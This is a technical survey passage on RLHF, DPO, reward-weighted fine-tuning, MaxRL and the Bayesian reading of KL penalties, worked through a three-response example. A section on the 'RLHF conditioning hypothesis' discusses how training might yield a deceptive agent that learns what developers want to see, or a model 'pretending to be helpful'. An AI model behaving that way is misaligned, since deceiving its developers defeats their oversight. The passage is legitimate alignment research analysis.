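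In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose that responses B and C start with the same token and A starts with a different one. The state value is 1.027 before the first token and 1.523 after the token shared by B and C, so that token has an advantage of 0.496. Finishing with C, which has a reward of 2, adds 0.477, whereas finishing with B subtracts 0.523. The totals are 0.973 for C and −0.027 for B, the same implicit rewards as before. Although DPO learns only from comparisons of whole responses, its optimal policy still determines how much each token contributes to a response's implicit reward.

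Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO's implicit reward can locate errors, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit reward fell at the altered words and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it comes from a few illustrative examples, so we don't know how reliably DPO locates errors.

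The token view also suggests a way to get better responses from a DPO model. By the one-step equation, a continuation that is likely under the optimal policy has a good combination of reward and reference probability. Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step, should therefore find good summaries. Keeping five partial responses instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 posts. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

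DPO often makes preferred responses *less* likely. Its implicit reward, averaged over responses from the reference policy, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference policy. In the three-response example, this average is −0.327 at the optimum. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before running DPO. If the reference policy then reproduces the distribution of those responses, any change DPO makes to the policy must lower their average log-probability.

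Rafailov and colleagues go further and prove that any language model's logits, its raw scores for the next token, are optimal Q-values for some reward function. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the policy unchanged, the same degree of freedom that Levine describes. But the theorem applies even to a model with random weights, for which the reward function would be meaningless. We therefore can't infer from it whether a model evaluates the consequences of its words, let alone whether it pursues reward, which researchers dispute. Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO adjusts the reward function for which the model's policy is already optimal, and "does not train a policy to maximize reward".

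### Soft Q-learning for language models

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to train language models with a reward. It writes the Q-value of a token as a state value plus β times the token's log ratio, and fits this Q-value to the observed rewards by squared error. The paper proves that if every round of fitting is exact, the method produces the same sequence of policies as a modified version of PPO.

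On summarisation and dialogue, using models with a billion weights, the Q-learning method and PPO did about equally well on the RLHF objective, but an AI judge consistently preferred the Q-learning method's responses. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the matching version of PPO uses a different penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and real training doesn't fit each round exactly.

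*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference. Its method estimates the value of each prompt in advance and adds up the log ratios of the response's tokens, so path consistency holds automatically within the response. Training then only has to make the total equal the final reward. Like path consistency learning, the method can use solutions from other models or people.

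They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on programming contest problems with this method and with PPO, using the same β. With a single attempt per test problem, PPO solved 8.4%, while the new method solved 6.0% when trained on the model's own samples and 6.3% when half the training data came from stored solutions. But the new method solved more problems than PPO with ten attempts. PPO had quickly learned to give one solution per problem, so extra attempts helped it less.

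Both methods have the same optimum in theory. It keeps all correct solutions in the same proportions to one another as in the reference policy and makes incorrect ones much rarer. PPO lost much of this variety of correct solutions in practice, even though its objective would have rewarded keeping it.

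## Is training on good examples a form of reinforcement learning?

Soft Q-learning and policy gradients both learn from rewards, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no reward in its loss. Much of SFT's appeal is that the model copies good behaviour instead of searching for whatever scores well. But someone has to choose the examples, and if developers do this by sampling responses from a model, scoring them and keeping the best ones for fine-tuning, the scores shape the model much as a reward would. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) state the connection even more strongly in the title of their paper, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

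How closely supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matches reinforcement learning depends on how developers choose and weight the examples. Some versions of SFT have exactly the same expected gradient. Others match it for only one step, and on a fixed dataset the SFT objective is just part of a lower bound on the expected reward.

### Weighting samples by their reward

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Dayan and Hinton, who applied expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, to reinforcement learning in 1997. In 2007, Peters and Schaal developed it into reward-weighted regression for controlling robots.

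Each round of reward-weighted regression starts by sampling responses from the current policy, π_old. It then weights each response by its reward, which can't be negative, and fits a new policy to the weighted responses by maximum likelihood. This is SFT on the model's own samples, except that a response with a reward of 2 counts as two examples. With many samples, the new policy maximises

Σ π_old(y) r(y) log π(y).

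If the policy can represent any distribution, it reproduces the weighted frequencies of the responses:

π_new(y) = π_old(y) r(y) / R(π_old),

where R(π) is the expected reward under π, without a KL penalty. In the three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. One round changes the probabilities to 0, 0.429 and 0.571, and the expected reward rises from 0.7 to 1.571. Response A has disappeared for good, because later rounds can't sample it.

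In a task with many steps, the Q-value of an action replaces the reward. An action's new probability is its old probability times its Q-value, divided by the state value. Štrupl and colleagues show that this update never lowers the expected reward. For a single decision, their argument implies that each round raises the expected reward by exactly the variance of the reward divided by its mean, so improvement stops only when every response the policy still gives has the same reward.

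Štrupl and colleagues also prove that repeated rounds of reward-weighted regression converge to an optimal policy. The theorem requires positive rewards, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, exact Q-values and a policy that can represent any distribution. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Under these conditions, reward-weighted regression shares an optimum with ordinary reinforcement learning. They leave open what happens with neural networks, where they expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

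### The same target at different speeds

The two methods have more in common than where they end. We can write the policy gradient as

∇R(π) = R(π) × Σ π_target(y) ∇log π(y), where π_target(y) = π(y) r(y) / R(π).

The sum is the SFT gradient on the distribution that reward-weighted regression fits, so a policy gradient method and reward-weighted regression are exactly equivalent for the first small step. The equivalence fails after that because the policy gradient method draws new samples and recalculates the target after each small step, whereas reward-weighted regression fits the original target fully before sampling again.

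Adding a constant to every reward makes the difference visible:

| Constant added | Target for A, B and C | Original expected reward after one round | Rounds until C exceeds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.429, 0.571 | 1.571 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.294, 0.353, 0.353 | 1.059 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.467, 0.308, 0.224 | 0.757 | 58 |

The exact policy gradient changes the scores for A, B and C in the proportions −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26 in all three rows. A larger constant moves the target closer to the current policy, but it also increases R(π), and the two effects cancel. Reward-weighted regression doesn't multiply by R(π), so it slows down as the constant grows. Štrupl and colleagues point out this problem and note that Dayan and Hinton had already observed it.

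Subtracting a constant from the rewards can be worse. If the constant is the average reward of 0.7, A gets a negative weight. The first small step is again the exact policy gradient, but maximum likelihood now has no solution, because the objective grows without limit as the probability of A approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the negative examples as a simple way to avoid this failure. But the policy then stays closer to the one that produced the samples, so it can improve less before it needs new ones.

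### Exponential weights and the KL penalty

A different choice of weights avoids both problems. If we weight each sample from the reference policy by exp(r/β), the fitted policy is

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

which is the KL-regularised optimum. One round of weighted SFT therefore shares an optimum with the last stage of RLHF, provided that the network can represent it and the sample is large enough. Adding a constant to the rewards multiplies every weight by the same factor and changes nothing. The sample may have to be very large, though. With β = 0.1, a single C counts as much as 22,000 Bs, so a few responses can dominate the fit.

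The match with RLHF lasts for only one round. If we sample from the new policy and repeat the procedure with β = 1, the probabilities become:

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

As with repeated rounds of online DPO, the KL penalty weakens with each round, and its effective strength after n rounds is β/n. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that in a simpler method, where developers fine-tune a model on the best of its own samples, the only penalty for moving away from the starting model is the limited number of training rounds.

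Exponential weights can also favor a worse response when the same response can earn different rewards. Štrupl and colleagues report that Peters and Schaal claimed such transformations wouldn't change which policy is best, and they give a counterexample. One action always earns 1, while the other earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.667. With weights of 3^r, the first action has a weight of 3 and the second has an average weight of 3.667, so repeated rounds of training end at the second action, even though its average reward is lower.

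In this case, even the first round of weighted SFT misses the KL-regularised optimum. Starting from equal probabilities, it gives the gamble a probability of 55%, while the optimum for the corresponding β of 0.91 is 41%. Standard RLHF avoids this problem because a reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, but the problem remains for an agent whose success depends on how a customer replies.

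A related family of methods has the same weakness. They train a policy to predict which action led to a given result, then condition it on a good result. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that these methods reach near-optimal behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In a more random environment, a lucky result can make a bad action look good.

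### When a response is either right or wrong

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic checker that gives a reward of 1 to correct responses and 0 to the rest. Reward-weighted regression then becomes filtered SFT, in which the model generates responses and trains on those that pass. If p is the probability of a correct response to a prompt, the policy gradient is

∇p = p × average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own correct responses.

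The average is the ordinary SFT gradient on the model's current successes. This identity is exact for any network and any weights, even if the model can't represent a perfect policy. In the three-response example, if B and C are correct, p is 0.5. The SFT gradient on the successes then changes the scores for A, B and C in the proportions −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, and the policy gradient is half the SFT gradient.

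Many reinforcement learning programs also learn from failures by subtracting the success rate from the reward as a baseline, which makes incorrect responses less likely. The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so on average these programs make the same update as one that ignores every failure. Chung and colleagues showed that the baseline can still affect where training ends.

On a single prompt, the factor p changes only the size of the step, so both methods follow the same path if the steps are small enough and the samples are fresh. With many prompts, p determines how much weight each prompt gets. The policy gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by 0.9 for a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, and by 0.01 for one that it solves 1% of the time.

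Filtered SFT can reproduce these weights or remove them, depending on how many responses the developer keeps. If the model makes the same number of attempts at every prompt and the developer keeps every success, easy prompts supply more examples, and the average update is proportional to the policy gradient. If the model keeps trying until it has one success per prompt, every prompt has the same weight. The average update is then ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

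### From success rates to maximum likelihood

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that log p is the better objective. Developers would use it if a correct answer were simply a label to predict, as in image classification. But a language model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, so nobody can calculate p directly. Tajwar and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as a workaround.

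Their method, MaxRL, is based on the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The gradient of the first term is ∇p, the ordinary policy gradient. The later terms matter most when p is small. With N samples per prompt, MaxRL follows the gradient of the first N terms, so more samples bring its objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. To implement MaxRL, the program only has to divide the sum of the successes' gradients by the number of successes instead of by N, and skip prompts with no successes.

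On average, this multiplies the SFT gradient for a prompt by 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one success. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to show that MaxRL and the basic policy gradient fit the same target and differ only in how they weight prompts.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identify the objectives behind two other approaches. Rejection sampling, which discards incorrect responses, follows the gradient of log p. GRPO, a method that developers often use to train reasoning models, follows the gradient of the arcsine of √p. The arcsine appears because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). Ignoring its other details, the methods multiply the SFT gradient on a prompt's successes by these factors:

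| Method | Success rate 1% | Success rate 50% | Success rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| MaxRL with 16 samples | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These factors can decide whether a model learns at all. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where ordinary supervised learning provides the exact maximum likelihood gradient. The policy gradient method made almost no progress, even with 1,024 samples per image, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed supervised learning. A classifier that guesses among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, so its policy gradient factor is 0.001, while its MaxRL factor with 1,024 samples is 0.64.

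They found large differences on reasoning tasks too. When a small model learned to navigate mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than a standard policy gradient method with 128. When a model with 360 million weights trained repeatedly on the same school maths problems, MaxRL improved more slowly than the other methods at first but overtook them after about 30 passes through the data.

With 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks. It also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to solve the same share of problems at least once. All of these methods raise the probability of the model's own correct responses, so a shared target for each prompt doesn't guarantee similar models.

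Song and colleagues go further and use a single weighted SFT loss to train a model on ordinary text, example solutions and its own successes. They weight each correct response by one divided by the sampled success rate and give incorrect responses a weight of zero. They point out that the loss can still be used if a different model generates the responses. But the model in training is then fitted to the other model's successes, and the gradient of the loss generally no longer matches its reinforcement learning gradient.

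### What a fixed dataset guarantees

Most SFT datasets are of this kind, because people or older models wrote the examples before training began. Several recent papers therefore make the weaker claim that SFT maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

To derive the bound, let π_old be the policy or group of writers that produced the responses. We can write the expected reward of a new policy as

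R(π) = Σ π_old(y) r(y) × [π(y) / π_old(y)].

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the ratio in brackets, with non-negative rewards, gives

R(π) ≥ Σ π_old(y) r(y) log π(y) + C, where C = Σ π_old(y) r(y) [1 − log π_old(y)].

The sum is the objective of reward-weighted regression, and C doesn't depend on π. If all the rewards are 0 or 1, maximising the bound is the same as SFT on the good responses. In the three-response example, with the original rewards, the bound gives:

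| Policy | Expected reward | Lower bound | Lower bound without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.700 | −1.005 |
| After one round of reward-weighted regression | 1.571 | 1.227 | −0.478 |
| Always C | 2.000 | −∞ | −∞ |

The bound is exact at the policy that produced the data, so any policy with a higher bound than that policy also has a higher expected reward. But the policy with the highest expected reward has the lowest possible bound, because it never gives B, and B has a positive weight.

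This guarantee depends on the constant C. Without it, the right-hand side is at most zero, because log-probabilities are never positive. The expected reward is at least zero, so the inequality holds for every policy and gives no information about any of them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound without C. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) includes C in its lemma, but then drops it and claims that the remaining objective equals the expected reward at the original policy. In the example, that objective is −1.005 at the original policy, while the expected reward is 0.7.

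Dropping a constant doesn't affect training, since its gradient is zero. Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that improving the objective improves the policy is correct once C is restored. They also propose a version with standardised rewards, some of which are negative, and acknowledge that it no longer gives a proper lower bound.

### Can a tighter bound improve SFT?

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound to explain why SFT on carefully selected data often works well. They also propose importance-weighted SFT, which optimises a tighter bound. The general form replaces π_old with an auxiliary distribution q:

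R(π) ≥ Σ q(y) r(y) [1 + log (π(y)/q(y))].

Since the examples still come from π_old, each one gets an extra weight of q(y)/π_old(y). The closer q is to the current policy, the tighter the bound. If q is the current policy, held fixed during each update, the gradient is exactly the policy gradient, with the same correction for old data that Zhang applied to soft Q-learning. However, the weights can become very large when the current policy differs greatly from π_old. Qin and Springenberg report that their method solved 66.7% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

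Zhu and colleagues apply the same framework to dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each example by the probability that the model currently gives it. They state that DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's whenever these probabilities vary between examples. But their proof compares the bounds after dropping the constants, which differ between the two methods.

The claim is false once the constants are restored. Suppose again that B and C are correct and the model is still the reference policy. The DFT bound is then 0.289, while the SFT bound is 0.5, which equals the true success rate, so no valid bound could be tighter.

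DFT also has a simpler connection to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for reproducing an example word for word and 0 for anything else. The success rate is then π(y), the probability of the example, and the policy gradient is π(y) ∇log π(y). This is the DFT update when the weight is the probability of the whole response, so this form of DFT is reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward. For long responses, the probability of an exact match is tiny, and practical versions weight individual tokens instead.

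Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty to stop DFT from drifting away from the original model. After training with this penalty on 10,000 medical questions, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights averaged 42.0% on three medical tests, compared with 33.4% after SFT, 29.2% after DFT without the penalty and 42.3% after a reinforcement learning method. Zhu and colleagues use final accuracy as a proxy for how tight the bound is. But accuracy can improve for many reasons, so these results are stronger evidence that the penalty helps than that the theory is right.

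A loose bound doesn't mean that SFT on good examples works badly. If 1% of the original responses were good, the bound can never exceed 0.056, yet a model that copied only the good ones perfectly would succeed every time. For 0/1 rewards, taking logarithms first gives a better guarantee:

success rate of π ≥ exp(−KL(π_good ‖ π)),

where π_good is the distribution of the good examples. This follows because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It guarantees a success rate of 100% for a perfect copy.

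However, a network may not be able to copy the examples perfectly. Suppose that B and C are correct, but the model has to give A and B equal probability. SFT on the reference policy's successes gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, for a success rate of 70%. Reinforcement learning would train the model to always answer C. Filtered SFT would approach the same result if it kept drawing new samples from the updated model, with success rates of 79% after the second round and 86% after the third. On a fixed dataset, it would stay at 70%.

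### Self-play that reduces to SFT

SPIN, the self-play method from the first section, has the opposite relation to SFT. It looks like reinforcement learning, because the model keeps generating responses and training compares them with the examples, but its linear version has the same expected gradient as plain SFT because the self-play part averages to zero. Swamy and colleagues prove this by induction on the length of the response. Treating the whole response as a single choice gives a shorter derivation:

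Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always add up to 1, so this holds for every network, whereas the theorems about DPO and RLHF depend on what the policy can represent. Swamy and colleagues compare the self-play part to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for every response, which favors no response over another.

Individual updates still differ from SFT. If the model samples A in the three-response example, the self-play part lowers A's score by 0.5 and raises the scores of B and C by 0.3 and 0.2. If it samples C, C's score falls by 0.8, while A's rises by 0.5 and B's by 0.3. These changes cancel only on average, over many samples from the current policy.

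The original SPIN uses the logistic loss from DPO, which the theorem doesn't cover. At the first step, when the policy still equals the reference policy, every pair has the same weight. The self-play part therefore averages to zero, and the average update points in the same direction as SFT. After that, the weight of each pair depends on the gap between the implicit rewards of the example and the sample, so the self-play part can affect what the model learns.

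## Is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty the same as Bayesian conditioning?

A reward can be treated as evidence as well as a weight on training examples. Bayes' rule multiplies each possibility's prior probability by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The KL-regularised optimum has the same form, since it multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z. Korbak and Perez therefore treat the reference policy as a prior and exp(reward/β) as a likelihood, which makes the target of RLHF a Bayesian posterior.

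In the Bayesian reading, π_opt is the posterior, so maximising J means finding the available policy closest to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference and use it when they can't compute a posterior exactly.

### Rewards as evidence

Korbak and Perez imagine a yes/no observation, roughly "this response is optimal", and define its probability as exp(reward/β). A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the target. In the three-response example, the rewards of A, B and C become −2, −1 and 0:

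| Response | Prior | Likelihood, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

Halving β squares every likelihood, because exp(r/0.5) = exp(r) × exp(r). The last column therefore shows the result of updating on the same evidence twice. This is correct if two independent observations agreed, but overconfident if there was only one. Setting β to 0.02 is equivalent to updating on the same evidence 50 times.

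We can also sample from the posterior without training. If we sample from the reference policy and keep each response with a probability equal to its likelihood, the kept responses follow the posterior exactly. At β = 1, we would keep 37.8% of the samples in this example. Korbak and Perez consider the main benefit of the Bayesian view to be that it separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a way to approximate it. Developers can then ask whether a bad model had a bad target or a bad approximation.

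### Why reward maximisation collapses

Without the penalty, the best policy always answers C. Korbak and Perez call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They cite reports that text became less fluent and less varied after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

This happens because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Moving 1% of the probability from A to C always raises expected reward by 0.02, however rare A already is, so there is never a reason to stop. With the KL penalty, the penalty rises more and more steeply as A's probability approaches zero, and its slope has no limit, so the optimal policy keeps some probability on A.

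This is part of Korbak and Perez's case against the reinforcement learning framework. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Their example is generative distributional control, which trains towards a similar target but with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped. This comparison doesn't settle why the penalty helps, because removing the penalty also removes a protection against errors in the reward model, and those errors could produce degenerate text by themselves.

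Some alignment researchers also deny that collapse onto the best response is a flaw. They argue that randomness only makes the answer worse when we want the response that looks best. If we want several different answers, we could reward diversity directly, and closeness to web text seems a strange substitute for it. They see the penalty as a practical way to keep the policy exploring and to slow its changes enough that the reward model can be updated along with it. Defenders of the Bayesian view reply that people may never give reliable feedback on complex questions, so staying close to existing text remains valuable. They add that if the model's purpose is to predict the world, its original distribution is worth preserving for its own sake.

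### What should β be?

The reason for using the penalty affects how developers should set β. If the penalty is meant to limit the effect of reward-model error, β should be large when the reward model is unreliable and can shrink as the reward model improves. Stopping training early might serve the same purpose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which an explicit penalty gave a higher reward-model score at the same KL divergence but did not improve the true reward.

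If the penalty comes from a prior and the reward is a log-likelihood, β must equal 1. Any other value gives the evidence too much or too little weight. In practice, developers tune β by trial and error, and Korbak and Perez acknowledge that their view currently offers little guidance on such settings.

A third rationale treats the penalty as insurance. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that J(π) is the expected reward π would receive if an adversary changed the rewards to hurt it as much as possible within a budget. If the adversary lowers the reward of response y by Δ(y), the budget is

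Σ π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The adversary hurts a policy most by subtracting Δ(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] from the reward, and this Δ is also DPO's implicit reward. At the optimum of the three-response example, the adversary lowers C's reward by 0.973 and raises A's by 1.027 and B's by 0.027. All three responses then have a reward of 1.027, the value of J, so the policy can't gain by changing. Against a policy that always answers C, the adversary could lower C's reward by 1.609, to 0.391.

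J is therefore a lower bound on the expected true reward, provided the reward model's errors are within the budget. The budget allows large errors on rare responses. Suppose β = 1 and the reward model overrates a garbled response by 40, but the reference policy gives that response with probability 10^−20. The bound still holds if the model underrates every other response by about 0.0024. But a reward model that overrates every response, even slightly, exceeds the budget.

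On this rationale, β measures the reward errors that developers want to guard against, and doubling it doubles every error the policy can withstand. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that crosses a small grid to reach a reward worth 5 while avoiding water. A stronger penalty made the agent robust to larger changes in the rewards but lowered its guaranteed value.

These rationales imply different choices of β when an automatic checker makes no mistakes. A penalty meant as a leash or insurance policy is then unnecessary, so developers could set β to zero. A Bayesian would instead let β approach zero. If B and C are both correct, the policy in this limit answers B 60% of the time and C 40%, the same proportions as in the reference policy. When β is exactly zero, every mixture of B and C is equally good, including always answering C.

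### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues base a safety argument on the Bayesian result. They suggest that we may be able to understand a pre-trained language model as a predictor that models both the world and how text from the world reaches its training data. A prompt then conditions the model's predictions on the prompt's text having appeared. RLHF could supply conditions that are hard to write as a prompt, such as "the text that follows is helpful".

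The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is the idea that RLHF produces a predictor that implements some conditional of the pre-trained distribution, rather than an agent that optimises for reward. The difference matters for safety because developers working with a predictor can look for a safe conditional, such as one under which the model predicts a trustworthy human and not a malign AI. If the model is an agent, they have no reason to expect that changing the conditional will stop it from pursuing its objective, which it might do by deceiving them.

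Hubinger and colleagues also expect predictors to be less prone to deception. Prediction is a simple goal for a system that already models the world, while satisfying human preferences is complicated. A training process that favours simple solutions may therefore produce an honest predictor as easily as a deceptive agent with a simple goal of its own.

They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which it could fail:

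- A pre-trained model needs some machinery for planning in order to predict people who plan. RLHF might repurpose this machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the prediction.
- The conditional that earns a high reward might be complicated to encode in the weights. An agent with a simple goal that works out during training what its developers want to see could be a simpler solution.

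A KL penalty, or mixing ordinary pre-training into RLHF, might prevent the first failure by forcing the model to stay good at general prediction. It seems less likely to prevent the second. Even if the hypothesis is true, the rewards don't identify a single conditional. Training for helpfulness could condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

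### What the Bayesian result leaves open

Hubinger and colleagues write that if the Bayesian result holds in practice, RLHF with a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the conditioning hypothesis true. This seems too strong, because the result determines only how often the ideal model gives each response. A predictor and an agent could both produce exactly those frequencies on the training prompts and get the same score under J, so a network that reaches the posterior perfectly could be either one.

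The hypothesis also needs the prior to be the pre-trained predictor, but in the standard pipeline the reference policy is an SFT model. If SFT has already turned the model into something other than a predictor, the posterior comes from conditioning that model.

An ordinary reward model does not supply a real likelihood either. The Bradley-Terry model does give the probability p of a real event, such as a person preferring a response to A. But at β = 1, RLHF multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by the odds p/(1 − p), where Bayes' rule would multiply them by p. In the three-response example, p is 0.5 for A itself, 0.731 for B and 0.881 for C. Conditioning the reference policy on the event gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.387, 0.340 and 0.273, which is far from the KL-regularised optimum.

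Developers can fix this by changing the reward. Hubinger and colleagues propose asking people to estimate the probability that an output has some property, then using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. With β = 1, the optimal policy is then the reference policy conditioned on that property, to the extent that the estimates are accurate. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend bounded rewards, which limit how far the update can move the model.

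The match with conditioning also requires each response to have a fixed reward. If the reward depends on chance, conditioning on success favours risky responses, as exponentially weighted SFT did in the previous section, because a success is evidence of good luck as well as a good choice.

### Do trained models reach the posterior?

Korbak and Perez mention one regularity that their view doesn't explain. During RLHF training, the expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For small updates, however, this does follow from the formula for the posterior. As β falls from a large value, the gain in expected reward is approximately

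s × √(2 KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref)),

where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, this predicts a gain of 0.628, and the true gain is 0.650. Unfortunately, any small movement in a fixed direction gives a square-root pattern, though usually with a lower slope. The pattern therefore can't show that training follows the posterior.

Models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one way of answering and stop producing others that are equally good. Hubinger and colleagues see this as a sign that real RLHF departs from the Bayesian result and may also do so in more dangerous ways. But *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy can lose diversity because it matches the target correctly. In the target, a reward gap between two responses multiplies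 the ratio of their reference probabilities by exp(gap/β).

At β = 0.001, a typical low setting, the posterior in the three-response example gives B a probability of about 10^−434. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in its appendix that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every response some probability. The proof is correct, but no user will ever see a response as rare as B.

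When two responses have equal rewards, β has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities. If the reference policy gives one correct solution a thousand times less often than another correct solution, it stays a thousand times rarer however weak the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but rare responses by enough to cancel this difference. If B and C are both correct, adding β log (0.3/0.2) to C's reward makes them equally likely. In their tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, this method increased diversity with no loss of quality.

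*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective. It describes the KL penalty as opposing collapse and needing careful tuning, and proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The policy then settles on producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the three-response example, it produces B a third of the time and C two thirds. The method works only if the update treats the divisor as fixed, because otherwise the probabilities cancel and the new expected reward is a constant.

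*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the collapse in GRPO to minimising KL(π ‖ π_opt), which can reward a policy for concentrating on one good region of the target π_opt. It proposes approximating KL(π_opt ‖ π) as the objective. But if the network can represent the target, both divergences are smallest at the same policy, so the swap could help only by changing the path of training.

We can separate these explanations by looking at correct solutions with equal rewards. If training makes one of them much more dominant than it was under the reference policy, the policy has missed its target. PPO's loss of variety on programming problems in Cohen and colleagues' experiments appears to be a failure of this kind. If the solutions have different rewards and β is small, a Bayesian should expect collapse.

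### Code that trains towards a different target

Some programs would miss the posterior even with unlimited training, because their average update isn't the gradient of J. The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. If u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) for a sampled response, three common estimates are

- k1 = log u;
- k2 = ½ (log u)²;
- k3 = log u + 1/u − 1.

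Averaged over responses from the current policy, k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence, and k3 is usually less noisy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that adding either one to the loss and letting the software differentiate it generally gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's weights changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response, and differentiating the estimate misses the second effect.

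The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so a k1 loss adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of k2 is correct on average, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. The gradient of k3 is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the same results, and the latter combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

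Tang and Munos call the k3 penalty incidental. The extra term 1/u − 1 averages to zero, so multiplying it by any number doesn't bias the estimate. But the gradient of the loss comes entirely from this term, so multiplying it changes the strength of the penalty.

They report that the mistake appears in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. A policy trained this way has a different optimum, which for exact whole-response updates is

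π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example:

| β | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 1 | Swapped | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| 0.1 | Intended | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | Swapped | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.946 |

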